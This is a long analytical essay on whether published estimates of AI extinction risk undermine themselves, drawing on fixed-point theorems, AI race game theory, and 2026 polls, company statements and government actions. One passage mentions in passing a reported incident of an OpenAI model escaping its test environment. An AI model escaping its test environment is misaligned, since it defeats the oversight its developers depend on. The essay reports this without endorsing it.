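Cappelen and colleagues examine the problem of cooperation in most detail. They describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could escape destruction by AI. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, it may have no goals that lead it to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable any system that has such goals. They call a lasting ban a "cultural plateau", and it is the outcome that depends most directly on what people believe.

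The paper gives three obstacles to a ban: people disagree about the danger, governments and companies want the benefits of advanced AI, and they are in a race to get them. To show the disagreement, it quotes Amodei, who said in 2024 that "we don't have an emergency", only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". The doom argument assumes that people agree the danger is high, and people who expected to die would presumably find the benefits less tempting. The race is harder to remove. Cappelen and colleagues think the parties could fail to agree on a ban even if all of them thought advanced AI was too risky. A developer that succeeds keeps much of the reward but shares the danger with everyone, and a developer that stops leaves its rivals free to continue.

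A race could continue even if everyone believed the risk was high. Suppose ten companies are equally likely to cause doom, independently, and the total risk is 95%. Each company then has about a 26% chance of causing it, because the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.74 to the tenth power, or about 5%. If one company stops on its own, its leaders give up their profits and the total risk falls only to about 93%. If they cared only about themselves, they would do better to continue whenever the profits would make their lives more than about 35% better, supposing they survived. Yet if all ten companies stopped, the risk in this example would fall to zero, and almost any of these leaders would prefer that.

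Real developers differ in how dangerous they are. If most of the risk comes from two or three leading companies, a halt by those few could greatly reduce it even while others continued. Whether the halt covered every developer or only those few, each participant would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

Cappelen and colleagues mention several ways to enforce a ban. Governments could sign a treaty like the one against chemical weapons, or a taboo could develop like the one against human cloning. States could also restrict the specialised chips that large AI models need, which are scarce and extremely hard to make. Governments would still have to decide what to prohibit. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer than a ban on systems more powerful than today's, but much more drastic.

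The paper suggests that humanity could reach a ban through reflection, as it did with chattel slavery, but gives more attention to accidents. A serious accident could convince people that AI is dangerous and also show them what to ban, which is whatever capability caused it. Banning that capability would be a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because it stands out. A universally believed forecast could also convince people of the danger, but governments could not work out from a figure of 95% which capability to ban.

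Even then, the ban would have to last. Cappelen and colleagues want it to protect humanity for thousands of years, and they point out that no accident has influenced a technology for nearly that long. Their examples include the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But the doom argument needs far less time when an estimate has a date. A ban that began in 2027 and held until 2050 could make a forecast of doom by 2050 far too high, even if the ban collapsed in 2051.

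### How far the risk would fall

Belief in a high risk could make a ban much more likely and still leave the risk very high. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance that humanity is destroyed as the chance that all four survival stories fail, so they multiply the four chances of failure, each given that the earlier stories have failed. Someone who gives every story a 10% chance of success gets a P(doom) of about 66% (0.9⁴). To get 95% with equal chances for all four, they would have to give each story only about 1.3%.

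Suppose this person is right, everyone comes to believe the 95% estimate, and the only effect is to raise the chance of a successful ban from 1.3% to 12%. The risk then falls to about 85%. If the chance of a ban rises to 50% instead, the risk falls to about 48%.

A fall from 95% to 85% makes the original estimate self-undermining, and false in the sense of step 5, but the danger is still grave. Almost anyone who thought a 95% risk justified a halt would think the same of 85%.

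Precautions can also work as intended and still leave people no safer in the end. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that stops it. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody restricts further development. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues think safety researchers should also plan how to turn an accident, or a near miss, into support for a ban, though they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

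### Two mistaken inferences

Even if every step is correct, the conclusion is only that the estimate would be too high if everyone believed it. It does not follow that the estimate is too high now. Similarly, if every driver expected a rush-hour jam on the motorway at five o'clock, most would travel at another time and there would be no jam. But a driver who sets off at five for this reason will probably end up in a jam, because the other drivers did not expect one.

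A forecaster can accept the whole argument and still put the risk at 95%. Suppose the forecaster thinks the risk would be 20% if nearly everyone believed it was high and 98% otherwise, and sees a 4% chance of belief spreading that far. The overall estimate is 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.98, or about 95%. This estimate already accounts for the objection that near-universal belief would cut the risk to 20%. But if evidence that belief was spreading raised the chance of near-universal belief to 50%, the forecaster should lower the estimate to 59%.

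Schubert's sleepwalk bias is a better reason to suspect that today's high estimates are inflated. If forecasters generally underestimate how people will respond to danger, their estimates may be too high whether or not anyone believes them. But Schubert treats this as only one consideration among others, and thinks that people who have long studied existential risk may have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected.

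The opposite mistake is to take comfort from an estimate that is low only because other people are alarmed. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that governments will halt AI development, and puts the risk at 2% with a halt and 82% without one. The overall risk is then 10%. A minister reads that figure and opposes a halt because the danger seems too small to justify it. But the figure is low only because the forecaster expects a halt, so it doesn't show that going without one is safe. Cappelen and colleagues remark in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more useful for such decisions than the overall figure.

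According to *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists worry about a similar reaction. If they published forecasts that took future climate policies into account, the public might relax, and governments might then never adopt those policies.

The second turn is not inevitable, because people who hear a low estimate do not have to relax. People who live behind a dyke can think a flood is unlikely and still pay to maintain the dyke, because they know it keeps the water out. But readers of a P(doom) of 10% seldom know why the estimate is low. They cannot tell whether the forecaster thinks AI is not very dangerous, or thinks it is extremely dangerous but expects somebody else to stop it.

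## Estimates that remain correct when everyone believes them

If people can believe only "doom" or "no doom", each belief may turn out to be false when everyone holds it. But if they can choose any probability from 0 to 1, then under fairly mild conditions at least one estimate stays correct once everyone believes it, as three social scientists proved in 1954. Their proof doesn't show whether that estimate is 4% or 90%.

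### The response function

Let p be an estimate that everyone believes, and let the response function f(p) be the actual risk of doom that results. For example, f(0.95) = 0.20 means that the risk would be 20% if everyone believed it was 95%. An estimate remains correct when everyone believes it if f(p) = p, and such an estimate is called a fixed point. The estimate is too high if f(p) is less than p and too low if f(p) is greater than p. A 95% estimate would therefore undermine itself if f(0.95) were below 0.95.

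*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) defines the response in nearly the same way, as the probability that an event happens given that the published forecast is p. Perdomo has in mind predictions about students and patients, where this probability can be measured. A school could tell a thousand similar students that they had a 30% chance of dropping out, and count how many did.

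Nobody can do that with human extinction, which can happen only once, so f(p) here is a credence rather than a frequency. It is the credence that today's evidence would justify for somebody who also knew that everyone was going to believe p. A credence of 40% can be reasonable whether or not the laws of physics settle everything in advance. A physical chance, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays within an hour, might seem more objective, but if the laws do settle everything, every such chance is 0 or 1, and an estimate of 40% could not be correct whatever people believed.

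Because f(p) depends on evidence, two forecasters who know different things can have different response functions, and either may have to revise theirs after learning something new.

The response function includes only what a belief would cause, and leaves out what the belief would be evidence for. If everyone came to believe that the risk was 95%, an onlooker would suspect that they had learned something alarming about the technology, just as someone who sees a whole town carrying umbrellas will expect rain, although umbrellas do not cause it. For simplicity, the function also assumes that everyone believes the same number from now until the end of the period that the estimate covers.

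### The theorem of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it false. Correcting for this seems to lead to an endless regress. If a forecaster adjusts a figure to allow for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted figure, and the forecaster has to adjust it again.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that there is a way out. They assumed that the forecaster could predict correctly in private, and so knew how people would act on any given belief. They then proved that a correct public prediction exists if two conditions hold:

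- Boundedness: the quantity cannot fall below some finite number or rise above another.
- Continuity: a small enough change in what people believe produces only a small change in the result, so the graph of the response has no jumps.

Probabilities always meet the condition of boundedness, because they lie between 0 and 1. Everything therefore depends on continuity.

For a single number, a graph is enough for the proof. The horizontal axis shows the estimate p that people believe, and the vertical axis shows the resulting risk f(p), both from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of f starts at or above the diagonal, because a risk cannot be less than 0, and ends at or below it, because a risk cannot be more than 1. If the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and there f(p) = p.

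Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) = f(0) is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. Since g is continuous, it equals 0 for some p from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. Grunberg and Modigliani also covered forecasts of several quantities at once, for which they needed a harder result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem would apply if a forecaster published separate risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each risk depended on what people believed about all three.

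Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to elections in the same year. As in Kopec's race between Smith and Jones, a published forecast can help either candidate. Suppose a candidate would get 58% of the vote with no published forecast, but loses a fifth of a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. A pollster who publishes 58% will be wrong, because the candidate will get 56.4%, but one who publishes 56.7% will be right, because the candidate will then get about 56.7%.

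### When alarm steadily lowers the risk

A first example for AI is f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. The risk would be 60% if everyone thought there was no danger, and it would fall by five percentage points for every ten-point rise in the risk people believe in. The fixed point is 0.4, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If everyone believes the risk is 40%, they take just enough precautions to make it 40%.

A forecaster who did not know this could start with 90% and keep replacing the estimate with the risk that would follow from it:

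| Everyone believes | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15% |
| 15% | 52.5% |
| 52.5% | 33.8% |
| 33.8% | 43.1% |
| 43.1% | 38.4% |

The estimate alternates between too high and too low, but each step halves its distance from 40%, so the regress that worried Morgenstern converges on the right answer. The forecaster can work through these steps on paper and publish only the last figure.

The distance halves because the slope of f is −0.5. Near any fixed point, one round of correction multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f there. The error shrinks and the fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, while a steeper slope in either direction makes the error grow and the fixed point unstable.

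In this example, a 95% estimate undermines itself, because universal belief in it would lower the risk to 12.5%. But the fixed point, the estimate that remains correct when everyone believes it, is 40%, which almost anyone would call an emergency. If belief had less effect, the fixed point could be much higher. With f(p) = 0.95 − 0.1p, universal belief in a 95% risk lowers it to 85.5%, and the fixed point is about 86%. So someone can agree that belief in a high risk always lowers the risk and still hold a very high estimate that would remain correct if everyone shared it.

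If f decreases over the whole interval from 0 to 1, as it does in both these cases, it has at most one fixed point, because a decreasing curve can cross the rising line y = x at most once.

### When one number triggers a halt

Suppose governments have agreed to halt AI development if the accepted estimate reaches 50%, and to do nothing otherwise. The risk is 10% with the halt and 80% without it. So f(p) = 0.8 if p is below 0.5, and f(p) = 0.1 otherwise.

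This function has no fixed point, so any estimate would be wrong if everyone believed it. If everyone believes a figure below 50%, there is no halt and the risk is 80%. If they believe 50% or more, there is a halt and the risk is 10%. This is the closest that numerical estimates come to the liar paradox. A forecaster who starts at 90% and keeps correcting the estimate will go to 10%, then 80%, and alternate between those two figures forever.

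Rules with a threshold are common. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students when the predicted probability falls below a fixed level. But a threshold does not always remove the fixed point. If the governments had agreed to halt at 5% instead of 50%, an estimate of 10% would be correct when everyone believed it, because it would keep the halt in force and the halt would keep the risk at 10%. If they had agreed to halt only at 90%, 80% would be a fixed point, because an estimate of 80% would not trigger a halt and the risk would stay at 80%. A fixed point is missing only if the threshold is above 10% and no higher than 80%. The cycle of alarm and complacency therefore requires governments that would lift a halt once the risk had fallen, which they would not do if their threshold were low enough.

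The size of the jump also matters. Perdomo gives an example in which the true probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. This example has no fixed point either, but every forecast is off by only one point. In the treaty example, the best a forecaster can do is publish a figure just under 50%, which is about 30 points too low.

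Perdomo also proves that forecasters who choose at random which figure to publish can be right on average, even when the response to a forecast changes abruptly. In the treaty example, a forecaster could announce just under 50% with a probability of four in seven, and exactly 50% otherwise. The average risk would be 4/7 × 0.8 + 3/7 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the average forecast. This may be good enough for a school that makes forecasts about thousands of students. But there would be only one announcement about doom, and it would be either 30 points too low or 40 points too high.

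### Smoothing the threshold

A forecaster would rarely know what level of belief would trigger a halt. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. The chance of a halt then rises steadily over that range, so f falls in a straight line from 0.8 at 0.45 to 0.1 at 0.55. Since f no longer jumps, the theorem guarantees a fixed point. It satisfies 0.8 − 7(p − 0.45) = p, which gives p ≈ 0.494.

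So an estimate of 49.4% would be correct if everyone believed it, because the chance of a halt would then be 44%. But it is hard to reach by repeated correction, because the slope at the fixed point is −7, so each round makes the error seven times larger and reverses its direction. A forecaster who starts at 49%, less than half a point away, moves to 52%, then 31%, then 80%, and from then on alternates between 10% and 80% as before.

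In the smoothed example, a correct forecast exists even though the series of corrected forecasts never converges. A forecaster who knows f can find it by solving an equation, without publishing any wrong figures first. Buck mistakenly tied correct public prediction to convergence, arguing that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public if the corrected forecasts converge on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this misunderstands their theorem.

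Smaller corrections can also help. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, studies a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. Some of them, called "hermits", do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid whichever of two roads they think will be busy. A group made up entirely of hermits swings back and forth forever if they correct fully for the last mistake, but the swings die down if they correct only partly. The swings also die down with the smoothed threshold, as long as each correction covers less than a quarter of the gap. A forecaster who starts at 90% and corrects for a tenth of the gap each time is at 49.5% after eight steps.

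This works well on paper, but doing it in public could be dangerous, because each round might take years and the risk could be close to 80% during half of the rounds.

### Resignation and more than one fixed point

In all the examples so far, greater belief in the danger has either reduced it or left it unchanged. But a very bleak forecast may make people give up. Suppose f falls linearly from 0.6 at p = 0 to 0.2 at p = 0.5, because people take more precautions as they become more worried. Beyond p = 0.5 they start to give up, so f rises linearly to 0.9 at p = 0.75 and stays there.

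This function has three fixed points. On the falling stretch, f(p) = 0.6 − 0.8p, which equals p at p = 1/3. On the rising stretch, f(p) = 2.8p − 1.2, which equals p at p = 2/3. On the flat stretch, f(p) = 0.9, which equals p at p = 0.9.

The middle fixed point is unstable because the slope there is 2.8. If everyone believes 65%, the risk is 62%, and further corrections take the estimate to 54%, 30% and eventually 33%. If everyone believes 68%, the risk is 70%, and further corrections take the estimate to 77% and then 90%. A difference of three percentage points in the initial belief therefore determines whether the risk ends up at 33% or 90%. The other two are stable because the slope is −0.8 at 1/3 and 0 at 0.9.

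The argument that very high estimates undermine themselves hardly applies here. If everyone believed the risk was 95%, it would be 90%, and if everyone believed it was 90%, they would be right. Two people could agree about the technology and about how people behave, yet one could publish 33% and the other 90%, and either figure would be correct if everyone believed it. The response function alone does not determine which figure they should publish.

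Imitation can produce several fixed points without resignation. Besides hermits, Palacio-Vera's model contains "trackers", who do whatever they expect most others to do. Merton's bank depositors are an example. When everyone in the model is a tracker, any prediction that people fully believe comes true.

Some AI developers may also be trackers, who would stop if they expected their rivals to stop and otherwise carry on. If they all expect a race and therefore believe the risk is high, they will race, and the risk will be high. A shared belief that the risk is low because everyone will halt would also prove correct, since they would all halt.

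Other developers may be hermits, whom Palacio-Vera describes as following the rule that they should cooperate if the common good is in peril and otherwise need not. Such a company would stop if it expected no others to stop, and continue if it expected that they would. This response moves the risk back towards the middle, as in the first example.

### Votes, prices and probabilities

Critics of the theorem accept the proof but doubt that its conditions hold. Harel collects several of their objections and concludes that correct prediction is sometimes impossible. Most of these objections concern votes or prices, and some are no longer convincing when the forecast is a probability.

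K. E. Aubert objected in 1982 that elections are not continuous. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate can get 40% or 50% of the vote but not 44%, so if the graph would cross the diagonal at 44%, no forecast can be exactly right. The cosmologist John Barrow made the same objection to Simon's argument, writing in a letter to a newspaper that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

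This objection does not apply to P(doom), because the forecast is a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Doom and the signing of a treaty are yes-or-no events, but the probability that a government signs can rise gradually as its ministers grow more worried.

Rounding is a more serious problem. Øfsti and Østerberg pointed out that a forecast of 42.8752% reaches voters as 43%, and that most of them would treat the two figures alike even if they saw every decimal. Their response then stays the same over a range of forecasts and jumps at certain points. The same surely happens with AI risk. Few people would act differently on hearing 42% instead of 43%, and some may hear only "low", "middling" or "high".

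Still, rounding does little harm if the response is gentle. If f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, as before, and people round whatever they hear to the nearest multiple of 25%, they take a published 40% as 50%, and the risk is 35%. If the forecaster then publishes 35%, people round it to 25%, and the risk is 47.5%. No estimate is exactly right. But a forecaster who publishes 38% is only three points off, because people round it to 50% and the risk is 35%. That error hardly matters when nobody can measure the risk so accurately.

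Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, argued for discontinuity using the example of shop prices. Retailers charge $39.99 because they think many customers will refuse to pay $40. If they are right, sales drop suddenly at $40. According to Harel, Henshel also suggested that the theorem might not apply to anything.

This is the strongest objection for P(doom), because politicians could also treat a round number such as 10% or 50% as the point at which they must act. Thousands of shoppers with different limits would produce many small jumps, which come close to a smooth curve. But only a few governments could order an effective halt, so a single decision could change the risk a lot. As in the smoothed example, f usually stays continuous because the forecaster doesn't know those governments' thresholds. That uncertainty disappears if the governments publish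 their thresholds in advance. A treaty that named an exact figure might therefore be a good treaty and still make it impossible to publish a correct estimate.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) uses a model of market exchange under uncertainty to show that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The proof for a single number with a continuous response still holds, but a more ambitious forecast, such as a rule for updating P(doom) after every new AI model, accident or treaty, may have no self-consistent version.

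Harel also objects that f is undefined when people respond with an invention nobody could have foreseen. But defining f requires only a probability, and a forecaster can allow for an invention without being able to describe it, as with Harel's asteroid. Harel grants that people also invent things without a forecast to prompt them, so the difficulty is not unique to public predictions. A forecast can, however, make an invention more likely. If greater alarm leads to more research on controlling AI, the chance of a breakthrough rises with p, which is another reason for f to fall.

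The last objection is that some people, like Harel's wheat growers, want to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared predicting such people's behavior to matching coins with an opponent who sees the forecaster's coin first, and Harel reaches the same result with a formal two-stage game. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives an everyday example of a friend who deliberately spoils a prediction of how fast the reader will run a half marathon.

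The argument also holds for probabilities, as long as the opponent can adjust the risk at will. But it is hard to see who would do this with the risk of human extinction. A company that wanted to embarrass a forecaster who had said 40% would have to make AI safer or more dangerous than the forecast implied. It would also gain little, because the outcome could not show whether the risk had been 40% or 20%.

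### Knowing the response

Even where a fixed point certainly exists, forecasters still have to find it. The correct prediction depends on how far people will believe it. Palacio-Vera observes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know this, along with the rest of the response function, and concludes that forecasters may never learn what the correct public prediction is.

In the first example, 40% is correct if everyone believes it. Suppose instead that only a fifth of people believe the published forecast, that the rest still think the risk is 10%, and that the risk depends on the average belief. If the forecaster publishes p, the average belief is 0.2p + 0.08 and the risk is 0.56 − 0.1p, so the forecast is correct if p is 51%. Two forecasters who otherwise agree should therefore publish different numbers if they expect different shares of people to believe them.

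In some fields, forecasters can learn by trial and error how people respond to a forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who starts out knowing nothing about the response can publish forecasts, watch what happens and adjust until the forecasts are correct on average. This works even if a small change in the forecast can change the response abruptly. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A school that makes predictions about its students every year can repeat the process often enough. Forecasters of AI doom can't, because there is only one civilisation on which to test different values of P(doom), and they could not adjust their forecasts after doom occurred.

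Forecasters therefore have to judge the shape of f from indirect evidence. Øfsti and Østerberg argue in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* that Simon's proof rests more on assumptions about society than on mathematics. Their point applies to P(doom), because a theorem about continuous functions can't establish whether a 90% estimate would become wrong or remain correct once people believed it. That depends on whether they would act together, give up or race.

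## How people, companies and governments respond to high estimates

No public has ever believed that the chance of AI doom is as high as 95%, so researchers and pollsters have only seen how people react to much milder alarm. There is good evidence that warnings about AI change what people believe, much weaker evidence that these new beliefs change what people do, and almost none on whether their actions make AI safer or more dangerous.

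### How far a warning moves belief

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening human survival. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

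A few headlines about survival seem to change people's beliefs, but only slightly. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and by 0.25 in another, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

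An hour-long event may move people's estimates further. At the Harvard event where the poll question contained the word "unimpeded", Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk and then took questions from a moderator and the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 percentage points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

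*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker people have just heard. Soares is also one of its two authors. If the pattern is real, each new warning will change public opinion less as the arguments become familiar. Raising everyone's estimate of the risk to 95% would probably take something other than more talks.

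Neither study shows what people did afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article discusses only the effects on beliefs. Research on persuasion in general gives a reason not to assume that action follows. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to change the attitudes and behaviour of 14,779 people. The conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes showed no correlation with the effects on behaviour. Giving people information changed their attitudes but had no detectable effect on what they did. A P(doom) is also information, so hearing one may change people's attitudes without changing their behaviour.

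### Public support for a halt

The warnings of September 2026 were close to a natural experiment because they reached a very large audience within a few days. Most Americans were already worried. According to SmarterArticles, YouGov's October 2025 poll found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought humans were somewhat or very likely to lose control of it.

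Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) covers a survey that the polling firm Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, breaks the 63% down into 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain and 46% who called the risk large or moderate. The ten-point difference between 53% and 63% can't simply be credited to the warnings, because someone who puts the risk at 10% might well call it moderate but would not call the outcome likely.

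Repeating the same question is a better test. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in late September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The question is about daily life, so it could miss a change in beliefs about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of warnings, but liberals may have found them more convincing, or may have lost trust in the people who would have to keep AI safe.

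Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose a stop until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a larger shift in a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken three months earlier. They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

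Most of these people also worry more about a different danger from the one in many P(doom) estimates. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Rules on who can use a powerful model may satisfy someone who fears misuse, but they would do little about a model that nobody can control.

Politicians act on public concern only when it is strong as well as widespread. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. The paper argues that when voters care little about an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide it.

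The same paper tested which messages might change this. In the test, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages drawn from a pool of eighteen and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Of six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. This method only ranks messages against each other, so even the weakest might have persuaded people who saw it alone. The respondents also never had to act on the messages. Several of the authors work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, though one might expect such people to want the extinction message to succeed.

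Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups held in July and August 2026, recommends that messages about AI risk start with current harms such as lost jobs, then describe an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and raise catastrophe only at the end. The firm found that this order worked with both men and women, conservative and liberal. However, focus groups are small, and these participants were reacting to a story that included no probabilities.

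### Companies that ask to be slowed down

Some of the people best placed to reduce the risk changed their position in September. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed. The four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

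Coxon's resignation may explain why Amodei's essay came out that week better than it explains why he wrote it. A researcher warned of catastrophe, another put the risk above 10%, and within a week their employers wanted to slow down, which looks like a self-undermining prediction. But Amodei dates the change of mind to "the last few months", before the resignation. He had also named a 10–25% chance of catastrophe in 2023 and gone on building more powerful models for three years, so a high estimate was evidently not enough to make him want to slow down. The speed of progress seems to have been the new element. Amodei warned in the essay that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

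It is also unclear how much the companies changed besides their position. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any of them could in theory slow down at any time, but that the companies' proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That may have been a sacrifice, but it delays fundraising and not necessarily the training of models.

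Agreement across the industry did not last long either. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) appeared four days after Amodei's essay, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing to accelerate. But on 2 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all still asked for strict limits, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds in its headline that nobody seems willing to slow the race.

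Companies that feared the risk but saw no point in stopping alone would call for a rule that bound everyone, and carry on developing AI until they got one. Their continued development therefore does not prove that their calls for a rule were empty.

### What governments did

Governments can make such a rule, but those in the United States mostly have not. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill, described in Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), has not become law. It is the closest thing in American politics to the halt envisioned in the doom argument. Common Dreams reports that another senator, Chris Van Hollen, called for mandatory safeguards and testing.

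On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

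Public opinion could explain Trump's softer tone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, in a poll published a month before the midterm elections. About eight in ten said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). If voters' fears did influence Trump, they changed what he said about guardrails but produced no binding limit on development.

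The strongest action of the year came before any of this. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, and it explicitly did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

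These events are good evidence that a government can take a leading model off the market within days when it wants to, which supports the doom argument's premise that people can act. They do little to show that belief in doom makes governments act, since the September warnings came too late to have caused the events in June. Older warnings may have contributed, but so may worries about hacking or foreign access, and the export controls suggest foreign access. Withdrawing a model from customers also does not stop its developer from training the next one.

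In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Because the law is binding and explicitly about catastrophic risk, it is a clearer case of alarm leading to law than anything the federal government has done. It still lets companies develop whatever they like, as long as they make the required disclosures.

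High estimates may have little influence on governments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show how their choices would change the outcome.

### Fear without a remedy

Alarm can also make people give up, so a very bleak forecast could become a second fixed point. Psychologists have studied this possibility for decades through fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people. They distinguish how serious a threat seems from perceived efficacy, people's confidence that they can do something about it. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also convinced people that a remedy existed and that they could use it. Frightening messages that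 didn't do this produced the most defensive reactions, such as denial.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a later and larger review, is more reassuring. It combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which puts the average person who saw a frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they included a remedy, but the review found no circumstances in which they backfired.

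The same may not be true of AI. Much of this research concerns health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. Few people can do anything comparable about AI, so perceived efficacy is likely to be low. The estimate itself may lower it further. An unconditional P(doom) of 95% implies that whatever people try will probably fail, whereas "95% unless we stop" implies that stopping would help.

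Climate change is a closer comparison, because there too nobody can remove the danger alone. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman, Marks et al., 2021) reports a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. This shows that fatalistic belief can be common, but not that it makes people passive, since someone can agree that humanity is doomed and still join protests.

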